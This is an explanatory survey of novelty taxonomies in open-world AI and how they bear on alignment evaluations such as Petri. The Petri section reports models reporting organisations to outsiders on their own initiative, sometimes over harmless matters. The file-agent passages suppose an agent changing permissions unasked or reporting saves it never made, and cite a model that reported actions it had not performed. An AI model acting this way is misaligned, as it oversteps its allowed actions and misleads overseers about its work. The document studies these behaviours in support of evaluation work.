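# Taxonomies of novelty in open-world AI and what they imply for safety evaluation

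## Closed worlds, open worlds and alignment evaluations

Open-world AI is the study of systems that have to keep working in situations their designers did not anticipate and their training data did not cover. For example, a program that identifies moths from photographs may receive a picture of a species that is not on its list, or a program that plays a board game may face dice with different odds. Researchers in this field and the related field of anomaly detection have drawn up taxonomies of novelty, which sort the ways a situation can be new to a system: a new example of a familiar kind, a new kind of object, a change in how the world responds to actions, or a change in what somebody wants.

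Alignment evaluations test whether an AI model behaves as intended. Developers run them before releasing a model, and outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) run their own. Every test covers a limited set of situations, and the model will meet others in use. The value of a good result therefore depends on which kinds of situation the test varied and which it held fixed. The taxonomies of novelty provide terms for describing this.

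### The closed-world assumption

In logic, the closed-world assumption treats any statement not known to be true as false. For example, if a railway timetable lists no train at 3.15, people conclude that there is none. The phrase has a related meaning in machine learning, which *Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) expresses in terms of sets. K is the set of categories in the training data, and T is the set of categories that turn up in use. In a closed world T = K, whereas in an open world K is only a part of T, and the system has no label for the remaining categories.

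The closed version can fit poorly, as it does for moths. *Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports that biologists have yet to describe an estimated 86 percent of land species, so no training set could include them all. The Central American part of its image collection has 636 moth species for training and another 1,724, from the same region and its edges, that are not in the training set. An ordinary classifier trained on the 636 species assigns them probabilities that add up to one. It has no output for "none of these", so it gives a photograph of any other species one of the 636 names, often with high confidence.

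The usual fix is to score how unfamiliar each image looks and reject those above a threshold. This now works well on average. *CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested one such method on the same Central American moths. The method scored a randomly chosen unknown species as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen known one about 96 percent of the time when the unknown was a local moth, and 99 percent when it was not a moth. The gap reflects the main difficulty, which is that a new species closely resembling a known one does not look anomalous.

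For general-purpose models, the list of training labels is no longer the right boundary between known and novel concepts. A vision-language model, which compares images with written descriptions, can often recognise concepts that are not on any list. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) therefore sets the boundary separately for each model. It counts a concept as recognised if the similarity the model computes between the image and the concept's description exceeds that model's threshold, so the same image can count as known for one model and novel for another.

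Games involve closed-world assumptions about rules as well as objects. Suppose a Monopoly program values each property by the chance that an opponent will land on it, and was designed for two fair six-sided dice. The chance of rolling a total of seven is then 1 in 6. If somebody adds a third die, the chance drops to 15 in 216, about 7 percent, and every valuation based on the old figure is wrong. A detector that checks only for unfamiliar objects on the board would miss this change, because the board, pieces and opponents are the same as before.

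*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) defines the field broadly enough to include both the moth and the dice. In an open world, as the paper defines it, sudden, unannounced changes degrade an agent's performance because nobody designed or trained it for the new conditions. The agent has to recover by itself, with little time and little experience. The definition excludes self-driving cars whose makers collect data from the whole fleet and then send out a new version, because the developers do the adapting.

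Much of the work on this broader problem came out of SAIL-ON, a programme that the US military's research agency, DARPA, ran from 2019 to 2023. Its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defines novelty as situations that violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment or their interactions. It also explains that methods for rejecting unknown categories were not enough because they do not apply when the environment, task or goal changes while a system is running. The programme aimed to find principles for measuring and describing novelty, build systems that act effectively when they encounter it, and test those systems in several settings, including a military one. DARPA chose ten teams to design agents and six to evaluate them. The evaluation teams built software that introduced novelties into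 Monopoly, Minecraft, Angry Birds, image recognition and other tasks. By the end of the programme, each agent had to handle eight types of novelty.

### Detecting, characterising and adapting

In DARPA's announcement of the programme, *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), programme manager Ted Senator said that a system must recognise that the world has changed, characterise how it changed, adapt its response, and then update its model of the world. A system can have one of the first three abilities without the others.

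A Monopoly agent built for SAIL-ON shows what each involves. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) describes how the agent records expected values for such things as rents and dice, and uses them to judge positions. Some changes are easy to detect. For example, two ordinary dice cannot total 15. A loaded die is harder to detect because a fair die could have produced any single throw, so the agent relies on counts from many throws. It represents its uncertainty about the probabilities of the faces by a Dirichlet distribution, a standard probability distribution over sets of proportions, and after new throws it takes the most probable set.

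In effect, this adds imaginary earlier throws to the real ones. Suppose the agent starts with ten imaginary throws of each face, sixty in all, and a loaded die then shows a six in 30 of 60 real throws. The new estimate for a six is (30 + 10) / (60 + 60), or one third, which is twice the fair value of one sixth but still well short of the observed one half. The estimate characterises the change, and the agent adapts when it recalculates which positions are worth having. With a strong prior, it will adapt slowly even though the evidence of a change is already good.

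Characterisation matters most where one symptom has several possible causes. *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019) gives the example of an underwater vehicle that begins to veer to the right. The cause might be a cross-current, which the vehicle could handle with a controller that compensates for currents, or a misaligned propeller, which it could handle by revising its model of the propeller. A vehicle that has only noticed the veering has no basis for choosing between them. Sometimes the right response is to change nothing, which *AI Autonomy* (2022) explicitly allows for.

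The SAIL-ON results complicate this sequence. Holder and colleagues report that the teams' methods for characterising novelty did not significantly improve adaptation, and that performance after a change did not depend directly on detecting it accurately. Some agents coped without adapting because their methods never relied on the detail that had changed. These results are consistent with Langley's example, since diagnosis is useful only when different causes call for different responses. But they mean that good performance after a change is weak evidence that the agent noticed anything. This hardly matters for a game score, but it can matter a good deal for an assistant working on somebody's behalf, since the person may need to know that something has changed even if the work got done.

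### What an alignment evaluation consists of

An alignment evaluation has a scenario, a model under test, a judge and a score. All four are easy to see in Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025. A researcher writes a seed instruction, often no more than a paragraph, describing a situation to explore. A language model called the auditor turns the seed into a scenario. It invents the user, writes the system prompt (the standing instructions that the tested model receives), sends the messages and makes up the results of the tested model's tool calls. A second model, the target, is the one being tested, and a third judges the transcript. *Inspect Petri*, the documentation from Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now maintains the tool, lists more than 170 ready-made seeds and 38 dimensions for judging, each scored from 1 to 10 with a written justification. Anthropic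 has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

The judge can also be wrong. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) labelled 65 transcripts by hand for signs that the target suspected a test, and compared several judges with those labels. A judge that scored one dimension at a time agreed with the labels better than Petri's default judge, which scores every dimension in a single pass. Two published scores can therefore differ because of the judging as well as the models.

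In one of the first studies with Anthropic's *Petri*, researchers placed models as agents inside fictional organisations, gave them routine jobs such as summarising documents for the next day's meeting, and put evidence of wrongdoing deep in the files. They tested whether the model would report it to outsiders on its own initiative. Anthropic considers such reporting generally inappropriate for current systems because they see only part of the situation and often misread it. The researchers then removed one element of the scenario at a time. When the instructions no longer gave the model broad freedom to act, GPT-5's average score for whistleblowing fell from about 0.25 to under 0.05. Some models tried to report "wrongdoing" that was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy.

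A capability test could use the same documents and the same request, but it would check whether the summary was accurate and complete, so a model could get a perfect score while also sending the files to a regulator. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* distinguishes capability evaluations, which test what models can do, from alignment evaluations, which have to determine whether models will misbehave when they have the opportunity. The two also differ in which results are easier to interpret. In a capability evaluation, one success is enough to show that a model can do something, whereas a failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right prompt. In an alignment evaluation, one clear case of misbehaviour is informative by itself, but a clean record is hard to interpret because the misbehaviour may need a situation that never came up.

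*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) gives a reason to measure alignment separately from capability. It compared how well models work out which task a user wants done with how well they perform such tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and GDPVal, a set of professional tasks, 39 percent of the variation between models in this kind of alignment was independent of capability. The statistical support is stronger for Terminal-Bench than for GDPVal, and identifying the task is only a small part of what Petri tests for.

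### Generators, support and one task varied four ways

A generator is any process that produces test cases. Examples include a pair of dice, a game simulator, a folder of past conversations, and Petri's auditor together with its seeds. The support of a generator is the set of cases it can produce with nonzero probability. The support for the total of two ordinary dice is the whole numbers from 2 to 12. Loading one die so that sixes come up more often changes the probabilities but not the support. Adding a third die changes the support by making totals from 13 to 18 possible.

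The idea needs some care when a language model writes the cases, because almost any text then has a tiny probability and the support is nearly unlimited in theory. In practice, coverage depends on how often a kind of case appears. If an auditor produces some type of situation once in 100,000 scenarios, a run of 170 has less than a 0.2 percent chance of including it.

A single office task can illustrate the different kinds of novelty. An agent, here a language model with tools for reading and writing files, receives a request to summarise a text file of meeting notes and save the summary in the same directory, which it has done many times before.

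If the agent is given the notes of a different meeting, the names and decisions are new. This is instance novelty, a new case from the same generator. It hardly counts as novelty by DARPA's definition, because everything the agent assumed is still true.

Replacing the notes with a file type the agent has never encountered, such as the raw output of a laboratory instrument, introduces class novelty, meaning a kind of thing that was absent before. As with pictures, whether the file type is really new depends on the model. A model trained on much of the internet may have read a description of the format without ever opening such a file.

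An evaluator could instead keep the original notes and make the directory read-only. The agent's usual save action now fails because the dynamics, meaning the rules by which the environment's state changes, are different. An error message lets the agent detect the problem. To characterise it, the agent has to find out whether the disk is full, the path is wrong or somebody has withdrawn write permission. It can adapt by saving the summary elsewhere and saying so, or by asking. It could also change the permissions without asking, or report that it saved a file that does not exist. Both are alignment failures that cannot be detected by measuring summary quality. The false report is a realistic worry, since Ahlqvist and colleagues found that in long simulated work sessions Claude Opus 4.8 reported actions it had not performed.

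Finally, the requester's goal can change while the file and the directory stay the same. Perhaps the requester now wants a list of unresolved disputes instead of a summary. If the requester says so, the agent can simply follow the new instruction. If the only sign of the change is a puzzled reply to the first draft, the agent has to notice it and ask. Many tests give the agent no chance to do this. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) uses a scoring scheme for alignment benchmarks that gives zero to those that treat the user's request as fixed and complete.

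A generator that only writes new meeting notes can produce a million cases without including a read-only directory. More cases make the estimate for meeting notes more precise, but they don't show what the agent does when it cannot save. Anthropic's whistleblowing study was more varied, since it changed the wrongdoing, the role of the leadership and the agent's freedom to act. Anthropic does not describe those changes in terms of novelty, and none exactly matches the four variations here. The published comparisons did not introduce an unknown file type, block an action that used to work or change what the requester wanted. Any safety test with a reassuring result raises the same question of which of these variations it contained.

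## Novelty in the world, in the observations and in the agent

*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) defines novelty separately for the world, for what the agent observes and for the agent's internal state. These can differ, as when an agent encounters something new that leaves no trace in its observations, or when a faulty sensor makes a familiar scene look new. The framework gives conditions for deciding whether a situation is novel, but not a way to generate novel situations. SAIL-ON's Novelty Working Group later applied it to image classification, handwriting, text and Monopoly in a book with the same main title, edited by Boult and Scheirer (2024).

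### World, observation and agent state

Suppose a controller switches a cooler on and off to keep a store of vegetables between 2 and 5 °C. The world state, w, is a list of numbers describing the part of the world that matters, here the air temperature and humidity. The perceptual operator, P, turns the world state into an observation, x = P(w), which here contains the temperature but not the humidity. P covers the sensors and any processing of their signals, all of which the framework treats as external to the agent.

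The agent has an internal state, s. At each step, a recognition function, f, takes the observation and the current internal state and returns a new internal state and an action, which then changes the world state. N is the set of internal states that mean the agent has judged the situation to be novel. For a simple thermostat, N is empty, so it has no way to register novelty.

Experience, E, is the list of world states the agent has been through so far. It differs from memory, since a controller that stores nothing still has an E. In general, only an oracle, an observer with full access to the world, knows what E contains.

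The last ingredient is dissimilarity, a number of zero or more that expresses how much two states differ for the purposes of the task. D_w compares full world states, and D_o compares only what the perceptual operator lets through. Each has a threshold, δ_w or δ_o, which depends on the task and on the user's requirements. A new world state w′ is a world novelty if

min D_w(w, w′) > δ_w, taking the minimum over all w in E.

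A world state w′ is novel when even the most similar state in the agent's experience differs from it by more than the threshold. The condition for observation novelty is the same, but uses D_o and δ_o. Agent novelty occurs when f puts the agent into one of the states in N, or cannot match the observation to any internal state.

Suppose the store has been at 2, 3, 4 and 5 °C, dissimilarity is the difference in degrees, and the threshold is 3. Then 12 °C is novel because it is 7 degrees from the closest earlier value, 5 °C. But 7 °C is not novel, even though it has never occurred before, because it is only 2 degrees from 5 °C.

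The published conference version, *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, restricts the comparison to earlier states. If E already contained w′, the closest match would be w′ itself and nothing could be novel. The world state can also include probabilities, so a loaded die can be a world novelty even though it shows no new number. Novelty differs from surprise, which *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) defines as an event that was very improbable given the agent's knowledge. Ten sixes in a row from a fair die are surprising, but they are not a world novelty because the die has not changed.

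By this definition, an observation that f matches to a wrong state is not an agent novelty. For example, a moth of a new species is not an agent novelty if it is given one of the classifier's 636 familiar names.

### Combining the three conditions

The three conditions can hold in any combination, and some combinations have names. Two more names depend on regret, which is the loss from the action taken minus the loss from the best available action. World regret compares the agent's action with the best action given the full world state, while observation regret compares it with the best action given only the observations. The two can differ because the best decision on limited data can still turn out badly.

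| Type | Condition | Example in the cold store |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | World, observation and agent novelty all hold | A door jams open, the thermometer shows 12 °C and the controller registers an unknown condition |
| Imperceptible | World novelty without observation novelty | The humidity drops sharply, and there is no humidity sensor |
| Faux | Observation or agent novelty without world novelty | A loose wire makes the thermometer show 40 °C while the store is at 4 °C |
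| Ignored | World or observation novelty without agent novelty | The thermometer shows 12 °C and the controller treats it as ordinary warmth |
| Managed | World novelty with regret below a small threshold | The door jams open, and running the cooler nonstop, the usual response to warmth, is also the best one |
| Nuisance | World regret and observation regret differ significantly | Running the cooler less would have stopped the vegetables from drying out, but the temperature readings gave no reason to do so |

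The names overlap, so a drop in humidity that ruins the vegetables is imperceptible, ignored and a nuisance at the same time. Boult and colleagues' full table has 32 cells because it pairs each of the eight combinations of the three conditions with each of the four combinations of high or low values for the two kinds of regret.

The conference version stores the perceptual operator's settings in the world state, so a broken sensor is itself a change in the world. The loose wire is therefore a faux novelty only if the world dissimilarity measure ignores the condition of the sensors.

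*Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* (2021) applies these types of novelty to software that transcribes handwriting. In this setting, an unfamiliar character, writer or paper background is a world novelty, and it may or may not affect the transcription.

### CartPole and the role of regret

In CartPole, a standard control task, the agent pushes a cart left or right every 0.02 seconds to balance a pole standing on it. The pole has to stay within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. The world state includes gravity, the masses, the length of the pole, the strength of the push (normally 10) and any steady horizontal force on the cart (normally 0). The perceptual operator passes on only the position and velocity of the cart and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. The agent can therefore notice a change in gravity only from how the cart and pole move.

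Subtracting one world state from another would be a poor measure of dissimilarity here. The answer would depend on the units, and two runs of the same world would count as different because they start from slightly different positions. Boult and colleagues instead compare predictions. They take the observed states that come up in the new world and place both worlds in each of these states. They then apply the same push, one that is optimal in the old world, and measure how far apart the two worlds are one step later. The dissimilarity is the average squared difference:

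D_o(w, w′) = average of [P(T(M(w, x), a\*)) − P(T(M(w′, x), a\*))]²

Here M(w, x) is world w with its observable parts set to x, T advances the world by one step, and a\* is the push. A world always has zero dissimilarity from itself. If we ignore the pole's effect on the cart, a push of 10 changes the velocity of a cart of mass 1 by roughly 0.2 in one step, and a push of 15 changes it by roughly 0.3. A model built for a push of 10 would therefore be wrong about the change in velocity by roughly 0.1 each time the push is 15.

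The researchers then tested a near-optimal controller that never adapts. It simulates a push in each direction, using the old world's values, and picks the one it predicts will leave the pole closer to upright. Moderate changes to gravity, pole length or push strength made its predictions wrong but barely affected its performance, because it could still choose the better push. A steady horizontal force did lower its performance, and stronger forces lowered it more. Such a force changes which push is best, because a controller should push left more often when something is pushing the cart to the right.

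Regret separates the two kinds of change. The loss at a step is 1 if the pole or cart goes out of bounds and 0 otherwise. With moderately altered gravity, the controller's action and the best action both have a loss of 0, so regret is 0. With a horizontal force of 6, the controller can let the pole go out of bounds when a better push would have prevented it, and regret is 1 − 0 = 1. Positive regret means the agent could do better by updating its model. The change in push strength is therefore a managed novelty, which is unanimous if the agent detects it and ignored otherwise.

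An agent can have zero regret even when the outcome is as bad as it can be. When the horizontal force exceeds 10, neither push can overcome it and the pole falls whatever the agent does. The agent's action and the best available action both have a loss of 1, so regret is 1 − 1 = 0, and the formal definition counts this case as managed.

Boult and colleagues also imagine a second cart and pole that the agent cannot observe and that do not affect the first. Any change to them is imperceptible, and it is managed because it has no effect on regret. The change becomes a nuisance novelty if the experimenters also score the agent on detecting it, because the agent then loses points for missing something it could not observe.

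In *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D*, Boult, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) wrote that the original model could not be used as it stood, because it gave no method for setting the thresholds and comparing each new state with every earlier one took too much computation. They instead recorded 64 measurements over 3,000 normal runs and fitted a distribution to the 100 most extreme values of each. They also gave a testable definition of nuisance novelty, which requires the agent's regret to stay within two standard deviations of a baseline agent's normal average while world regret, which here includes detection, moves more than two standard deviations from its own average.

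The test used a three-dimensional CartPole with balls bouncing around the cart, and a separate team designed the novelties in secret. The agent detected new kinds of balls, and balls that attacked the cart, in every run. It detected altered relations between objects in 3 percent of runs and altered interactions in 1 percent, but these changes had little effect on its control of the pole. When balls attacked the cart, the agent kept the pole up for only 47 percent of the time on average, despite perfect detection, because fast balls could reach the cart before it moved away.

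### The types applied to a file-summarising agent

Boult and colleagues do not discuss language-model agents, so this application of their definitions is an unsourced interpretation. For the agent that summarises meeting notes, the world state includes the files, the permissions, the requester's wishes and the list of people who can read the directory. Its observations are the request, the notes and the tool messages, which it receives as text. Its experience consists of many sessions in which saving worked.

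If the directory becomes read-only, the save fails with an unfamiliar error message. The novelty is unanimous if the agent registers the new condition, and ignored if it continues as though the save had worked. It is managed if the agent saves the summary elsewhere and tells the requester. A bug in the save tool could produce the same message while the directory is still writable. That would be a faux novelty, and an agent that responded by changing the directory's permissions would be making an unnecessary change.

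Now suppose somebody sets the directory to copy its contents to a public website. The save tool returns its usual message, and the agent saves a summary that names employees who are about to lose their jobs. Saving the file there was the best action given what the agent had observed, so observation regret is zero. Anyone who knew about the website would have saved the file elsewhere, so world regret is high. The change is imperceptible and a nuisance in Boult and colleagues' sense.

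Agent novelty is the hardest of the three conditions to check for a language model, because nobody has identified which internal states belong to N. A model may write that something looks odd. If it instead does the right thing without comment, its behaviour does not show whether it noticed the change, as with the SAIL-ON agents.

The types also differ in significance when the loss is a harm. In CartPole, the fall of the pole is both the failure and the evidence of it. More generally, the framework counts a harm only if someone has included it in the loss function. If the summarising agent's loss function covers only summary quality, a leak of personal information produces zero regret and the novelty counts as managed. If a leak has a loss of 100 and a mediocre summary a loss of 1, the same novelty counts as a serious failure.

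Imperceptible novelty with high world regret and low observation regret is arguably the most dangerous type when harm is taken into account. A careful agent and a careless one will do the same thing, and may repeat it at every save because they observe no reason to stop. Ignored novelty may well be more common, but at least some of it leaves evidence in the observations, as the read-only error does. Better training could teach the agent to react to that evidence, or a second model reading the same transcript could catch it. If the transcript looks normal, neither remedy works, and protection has to come from limiting what the agent may do or giving it more information.

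The agent may be able to get some of that information itself. If it can look up the directory's sharing settings, the best policy given its observations may be to check them before saving anything confidential. An agent that skips the check then has positive observation regret, which an alignment evaluation can test for. The agent can usually also stop and ask. If the available actions include this option, far fewer harms count as unavoidable, so fewer are left out of the regret measure as the doomed pole is.

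### Novelty for an agent or for an environment

*NovPhy* (2023), a testbed for physical reasoning, lists three definitions of novelty. SAIL-ON defines it by violated assumptions, Langley by transformations of the environment, and Boult and colleagues by the world, the observations and the agent. The definitions differ on whether novelty depends on which agent encounters it. It does under Boult and colleagues' definition, because each agent has its own experience.

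In *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues treat novelty as a relation between an environment and an agent's knowledge. For example, a mass spectrometer may be novel to a patient but not to the doctor who uses it. Formally, an aspect of the environment is novel to an agent if the agent cannot derive a representation of it from its existing knowledge.

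They then sort novelties by their effect on the agent's plans. The agent has to learn about a prohibitive novelty before it can form any plan that works. An obstructive novelty makes a routine for carrying out some action fail, and a beneficial novelty allows a shorter plan. A "nuisance" novelty neither offers a better plan nor blocks the old one. Boult and colleagues use "nuisance" differently, for a disagreement between two kinds of regret.

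Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, object that agent-relative definitions prevent fair comparison, because under such definitions two agents can face the same novelty only if they have had identical experiences. For example, adding a third die to Monopoly is novel for an agent that has always used two, but perhaps not for one that has practised with different numbers of dice. They instead define novelty as the difference between two environments, which exists whether or not any agent has met it, and provide a formal language for describing such differences.

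The objection is especially strong for language models, because applying the condition for world novelty requires knowing E, and people outside the developer usually can't list what a model was trained on. An evaluator can still state exactly how a read-only directory differs from a writable one.

The environment-based definition also has a weakness, because the same change can test different agents differently. *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a room whose layout flips. This is a novelty for an agent that navigates from a fixed layout, but may not be for one that measures distances with a laser scanner. Other changes are new to an agent but irrelevant to its task, such as a change in the height of a lamp for a robot vacuum cleaner.

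The grid-world software NovelGym distinguishes a change in the environment from novelty for an agent. A transformation turns environment E into E′ and is described without reference to any agent. Whether it creates a novelty depends on the agent's knowledge, perception and representations, so researchers who compare agents have to control for these. NovelGym therefore measures adaptation against agents of similar ability that have no special means of handling novelty.

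Similarly, in the SAIL-ON trials that Holder and colleagues describe, the agent and a baseline both learned from normal cases before the change. One measure divides the agent's score after the change by the sum of both scores, so 0.5 means the agent had no advantage. In the three-dimensional CartPole test, the agent averaged 0.74 after new kinds of balls appeared and the baseline averaged 0.60, so the measure was 0.74 / 1.34, or about 0.55.

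Giving agents the same preparation makes the comparison reasonably fair when they start from scratch, but this is rarely possible with commercial language models, whose developers choose their own training data. An evaluator can compare how two such models handle the same read-only directory. To conclude that one handles unfamiliar situations better, the evaluator also needs evidence that the situation was unfamiliar to both. Otherwise, the better result may only reflect more practice with file permissions.

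### Novelty as the failure of every hypothesis

*Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer, 2025) uses information theory to generalise the framework. It replaces the three separate spaces with one template made up of a set of possible states, a measure of dissimilarity and a record of past observations. A researcher can make as many copies of the template as needed, for the world, the sensors, the agent or an evaluator, and link them with functions. An event is novel at a given time if it is outside the known set of an agent or evaluator at that time. An event can still be novel to one agent and not to another if their known sets differ, so the need for a fair comparison remains.

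The paper then extends the idea from single events to explanations. A learner has a set of hypotheses about the process that produces its observations. An observation contains identifying information if it helps to verify or rule out one of these hypotheses. When the observations have ruled out every hypothesis, the learner can infer that the true process was not in its set.

Suppose a learner's hypotheses are that a machine prints 000, 010 or 011. If the first digit is 1, all three are wrong and the learner has detected novelty after one digit. If the machine prints 001, the first 0 rules out nothing, the second rules out 010 and 011, and the final 1 rules out 000. Detection takes three digits here because 001 shares its first two digits with 000. The sample complexity is the number of observations the learner needs. For random processes such as dice, the learner usually can't be certain,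 so it uses one probability threshold for accepting a hypothesis and another for rejecting them all. Between the two thresholds, the answer is undetermined and the learner needs more data.

More data does not always help. The paper calls hypotheses observationally equivalent if the observations cannot verify or rule out any of them. An agent facing an imperceptible novelty is in this situation. For the file-summarising agent, the hypotheses that a directory is private and that it feeds a public website are equivalent as long as every save returns the same message. More saves would not distinguish the two, but checking the sharing settings could.

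## The eight-level novelty hierarchy of the SAIL-ON programme

DARPA defines novelty as a violated assumption, which covers almost any change, so the SAIL-ON teams needed a shared list of types. They began with three, which Kejriwal and Thomas (2025) illustrate with the Monopoly simulator they built for the programme in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*. A new type of building besides houses and hotels would be a class novelty. An attribute novelty changes a property of something familiar. For example, if the Boardwalk space turns from blue to lime green, it forms its own colour group, and its owner can build there without first buying Park Place, the other blue property. A representation novelty changes how the game specifies things, such as by turning the picture in a video game upside down.

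The programme's Novelty Working Group then sorted changes by the part of the world they affect. Holder and colleagues give the final version, with examples from chess. It has eight levels in three tiers. Each level covers one element of the world and includes the three original categories of novelty (new classes, attributes and representations).

| Tier | Level | What is new | Chess example |
|---|---|---|---|
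| Single entities | 1. Objects | Things without goals of their own | The board has more columns |
| Single entities | 2. Agents | Things that pursue goals | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Single entities | 3. Actions | The behaviour of other agents | The opponent takes more time per move |
| Multiple entities | 4. Relations | Static properties of the relationships between entities | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
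| Multiple entities | 5. Interactions | Dynamic properties of behaviour that affects several entities | Capturing an opponent's piece also costs the agent a piece |
| Complex phenomena | 6. Environments | Elements that do not depend on specific entities | Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square |
| Complex phenomena | 7. Goals | The objectives of other agents | A player has to capture one piece of each type to win |
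| Complex phenomena | 8. Events | Series of state changes that are not all the direct result of an agent's choice | Captured pieces return after a delay |

Level 7 covers the goals of other agents, and the programme mostly left the tested system's own goal alone.

Earlier versions of the hierarchy, such as the one in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2022), called level 6 "rules" and defined it as global constraints on all entities. The later definition, "environments", also includes local or temporary changes, such as wind in one part of a map. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) still used "rules" when it applied the hierarchy to a simulated air strike. One of its examples was a delay between every order to fire and the shot. Results for "rules" and "environments" may therefore cover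 somewhat different changes.

### Domains, scenario generators and transformations

These definitions leave a lot to judgement. Molineaux and colleagues wrote a formal test for each level because, they report, the groups generating novelties for the programme applied different standards. Their language, T-SAL, describes an environment as a domain and a scenario generator.

The domain lists the types of things that can exist, their properties and the ways they change. Actions have preconditions and effects. Events happen when certain triggers hold, without anybody choosing them. Processes change things continuously, as when a leaning pole leans further. The scenario generator draws the starting situation from probability distributions, including which objects are present and the values of their properties. It also contains a performance function, which scores each agent. In chess, the domain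 includes how a knight moves, and the scenario generator sets the initial layout of the pieces.

An R-transformation changes the domain. Of the thirty that Molineaux and colleagues define, ten change what can exist, six change what agents can do, eight change events and six change processes. A T-transformation changes the scenario generator, for example by replacing the performance function.

A single novelty can need both. One of the paper's examples limits how much agents can push in CartPole, the pole-balancing task, and it takes four steps:

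1. Add a property called the push budget, which each agent has.
2. Add a precondition to the push action, so that an agent can push only if its budget is greater than the force of the push.
3. Add an effect to the push action, so that each push lowers the budget by the force used.
4. Give every agent a starting budget of 100.

The first three steps are R-transformations and the fourth is a T-transformation. With a force of 1, an agent can push 99 times. This leaves a budget of 1, which is no longer greater than the force, so the agent can't push again to keep the pole from falling.

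The test for object novelty requires at least one step in such a list to add or move a type of object in the hierarchy of types, add a property that objects have, or replace the distribution that gives such a property its starting values. The property must also appear in the precondition of an action, the trigger of an event, the condition of a process or the performance function. Colour meets this requirement in Monopoly because players need a complete colour group before they can build. In a game whose rules never refer to colour, a new colour would fail this part of the test.

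A second CartPole example uses the third route. In this version of the task, moving blocks originally start with a velocity of 1 or −1, chosen at random for each block. The transformation supplies a new velocity generator that selects 2 or −2. Because a new generator replaces any old one for the same property, every block now starts twice as fast. The laws of motion, the types of object and the scoring do not change, but Molineaux and colleagues class the change as an object novelty.

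The tests for the higher levels concern how entities are connected. A relation novelty involves a static property that links two or more entities, such as a minimum distance that each cart must keep from each block. A property is static if no action or process alters it. An interaction novelty changes how an action affects a link between entities, as when agents gain the ability to switch to a different cart.

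Environment and event novelties differ in what triggers them. A jolt of gravity every 20 time units is an environment novelty because it depends only on the clock. A gravitational anomaly that pulls only moving carts is an event novelty because the agent's pushes help trigger it. In the chess examples, the advance of the pieces every three turns is an environment novelty because it happens whatever the players do, while the return of a captured piece is an event novelty because a player must first capture it.

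### Hard cases

The working group excluded instance novelty from level 1, so new objects of an existing type do not count as novel. Faster blocks do count, even though only their starting values have changed. The two rulings are consistent if objects drawn from the original generator are treated as instances and only those drawn from a replacement generator can be novel.

One scenario is enough to reveal the faster blocks, because no block could previously start at a velocity of 2. An agent would need to see several scenarios to detect another of Molineaux and colleagues' object novelties, in which every cart starts with a block less than 2 units away. If carts and blocks previously started at random points on a track 40 units long, a given block would have been that close to a given cart about 10 percent of the time. The old generator could therefore have produced the new arrangement by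 chance, and only the frequency of such scenarios has changed.

An extra die in Monopoly is a difficult case for excluding instances. Kejriwal and Thomas count it as a class novelty but describe it as a new member of an existing class, which the later rule would call an instance. The formal object test, read literally, can also miss the die if a designer adds it only by changing which objects are present, because the test does not cover that operation. Yet Kejriwal and Thomas note that a third die lowers the expected income from a colour group, because a player becomes less likely to land on two neighbouring properties in a row, while owning all four railroads remains lucrative. Excluding instances makes sense for another photograph of a known moth, but an extra copy of an object can matter a great deal when the rules require adding the copies together.

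The opponent's new chess opening is also hard to place. Holder and colleagues put it under agents, although an opening is a way of behaving and level 3 covers the behaviour of other agents. The formal tests partly explain this, because an action novelty must change an action's preconditions or effects, and a new opening uses the same legal moves as any other. But T-SAL has no obvious place for how an agent chooses among its legal moves. The opening would pass the agent test only if the designer described the opponent as a new type of agent or gave it a new property that some rule refers to.

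The swapped rooks and bishops have a similar problem. Holder and colleagues call the swap a relation novelty, but players change the position of pieces with every move. By the formal tests, position is therefore not static, and the swap looks more like an object novelty with new starting values.

Two teams sometimes put nearly the same change on different levels. Molineaux and colleagues count a change in the force with which other agents push as an agent novelty. In *NovPhy*, a physical-reasoning testbed based on Angry Birds, an existing agent called Air Turbulence pushes objects upwards. A stronger push counts as an action novelty, while a downward push counts as a goal novelty. The player observes only a different force in both cases, so the level depends on what the designers say the agent is trying to do.

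Chadwick and colleagues classify changes to one missile launcher under five levels. A longer range is an agent novelty, and the ability to move is an action novelty. Placing the launcher closer to something the attacking jet must not hit, such as a town, is a relation novelty. Moving towards the jet is an interaction novelty, and a new mission to destroy the jet is a goal novelty. They acknowledge that some novelties fit several levels, and they assign each to the one that fits best.

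The working group intended the levels to be mutually exclusive, but the formal tests do not guarantee this. For example, Molineaux and colleagues list the push budget under actions, but it passes the agent test because it adds a property of agents that a precondition refers to. It appears to fail the action test, which requires the changed action to belong to a different type of agent from the one under test, because the budget limits every agent.

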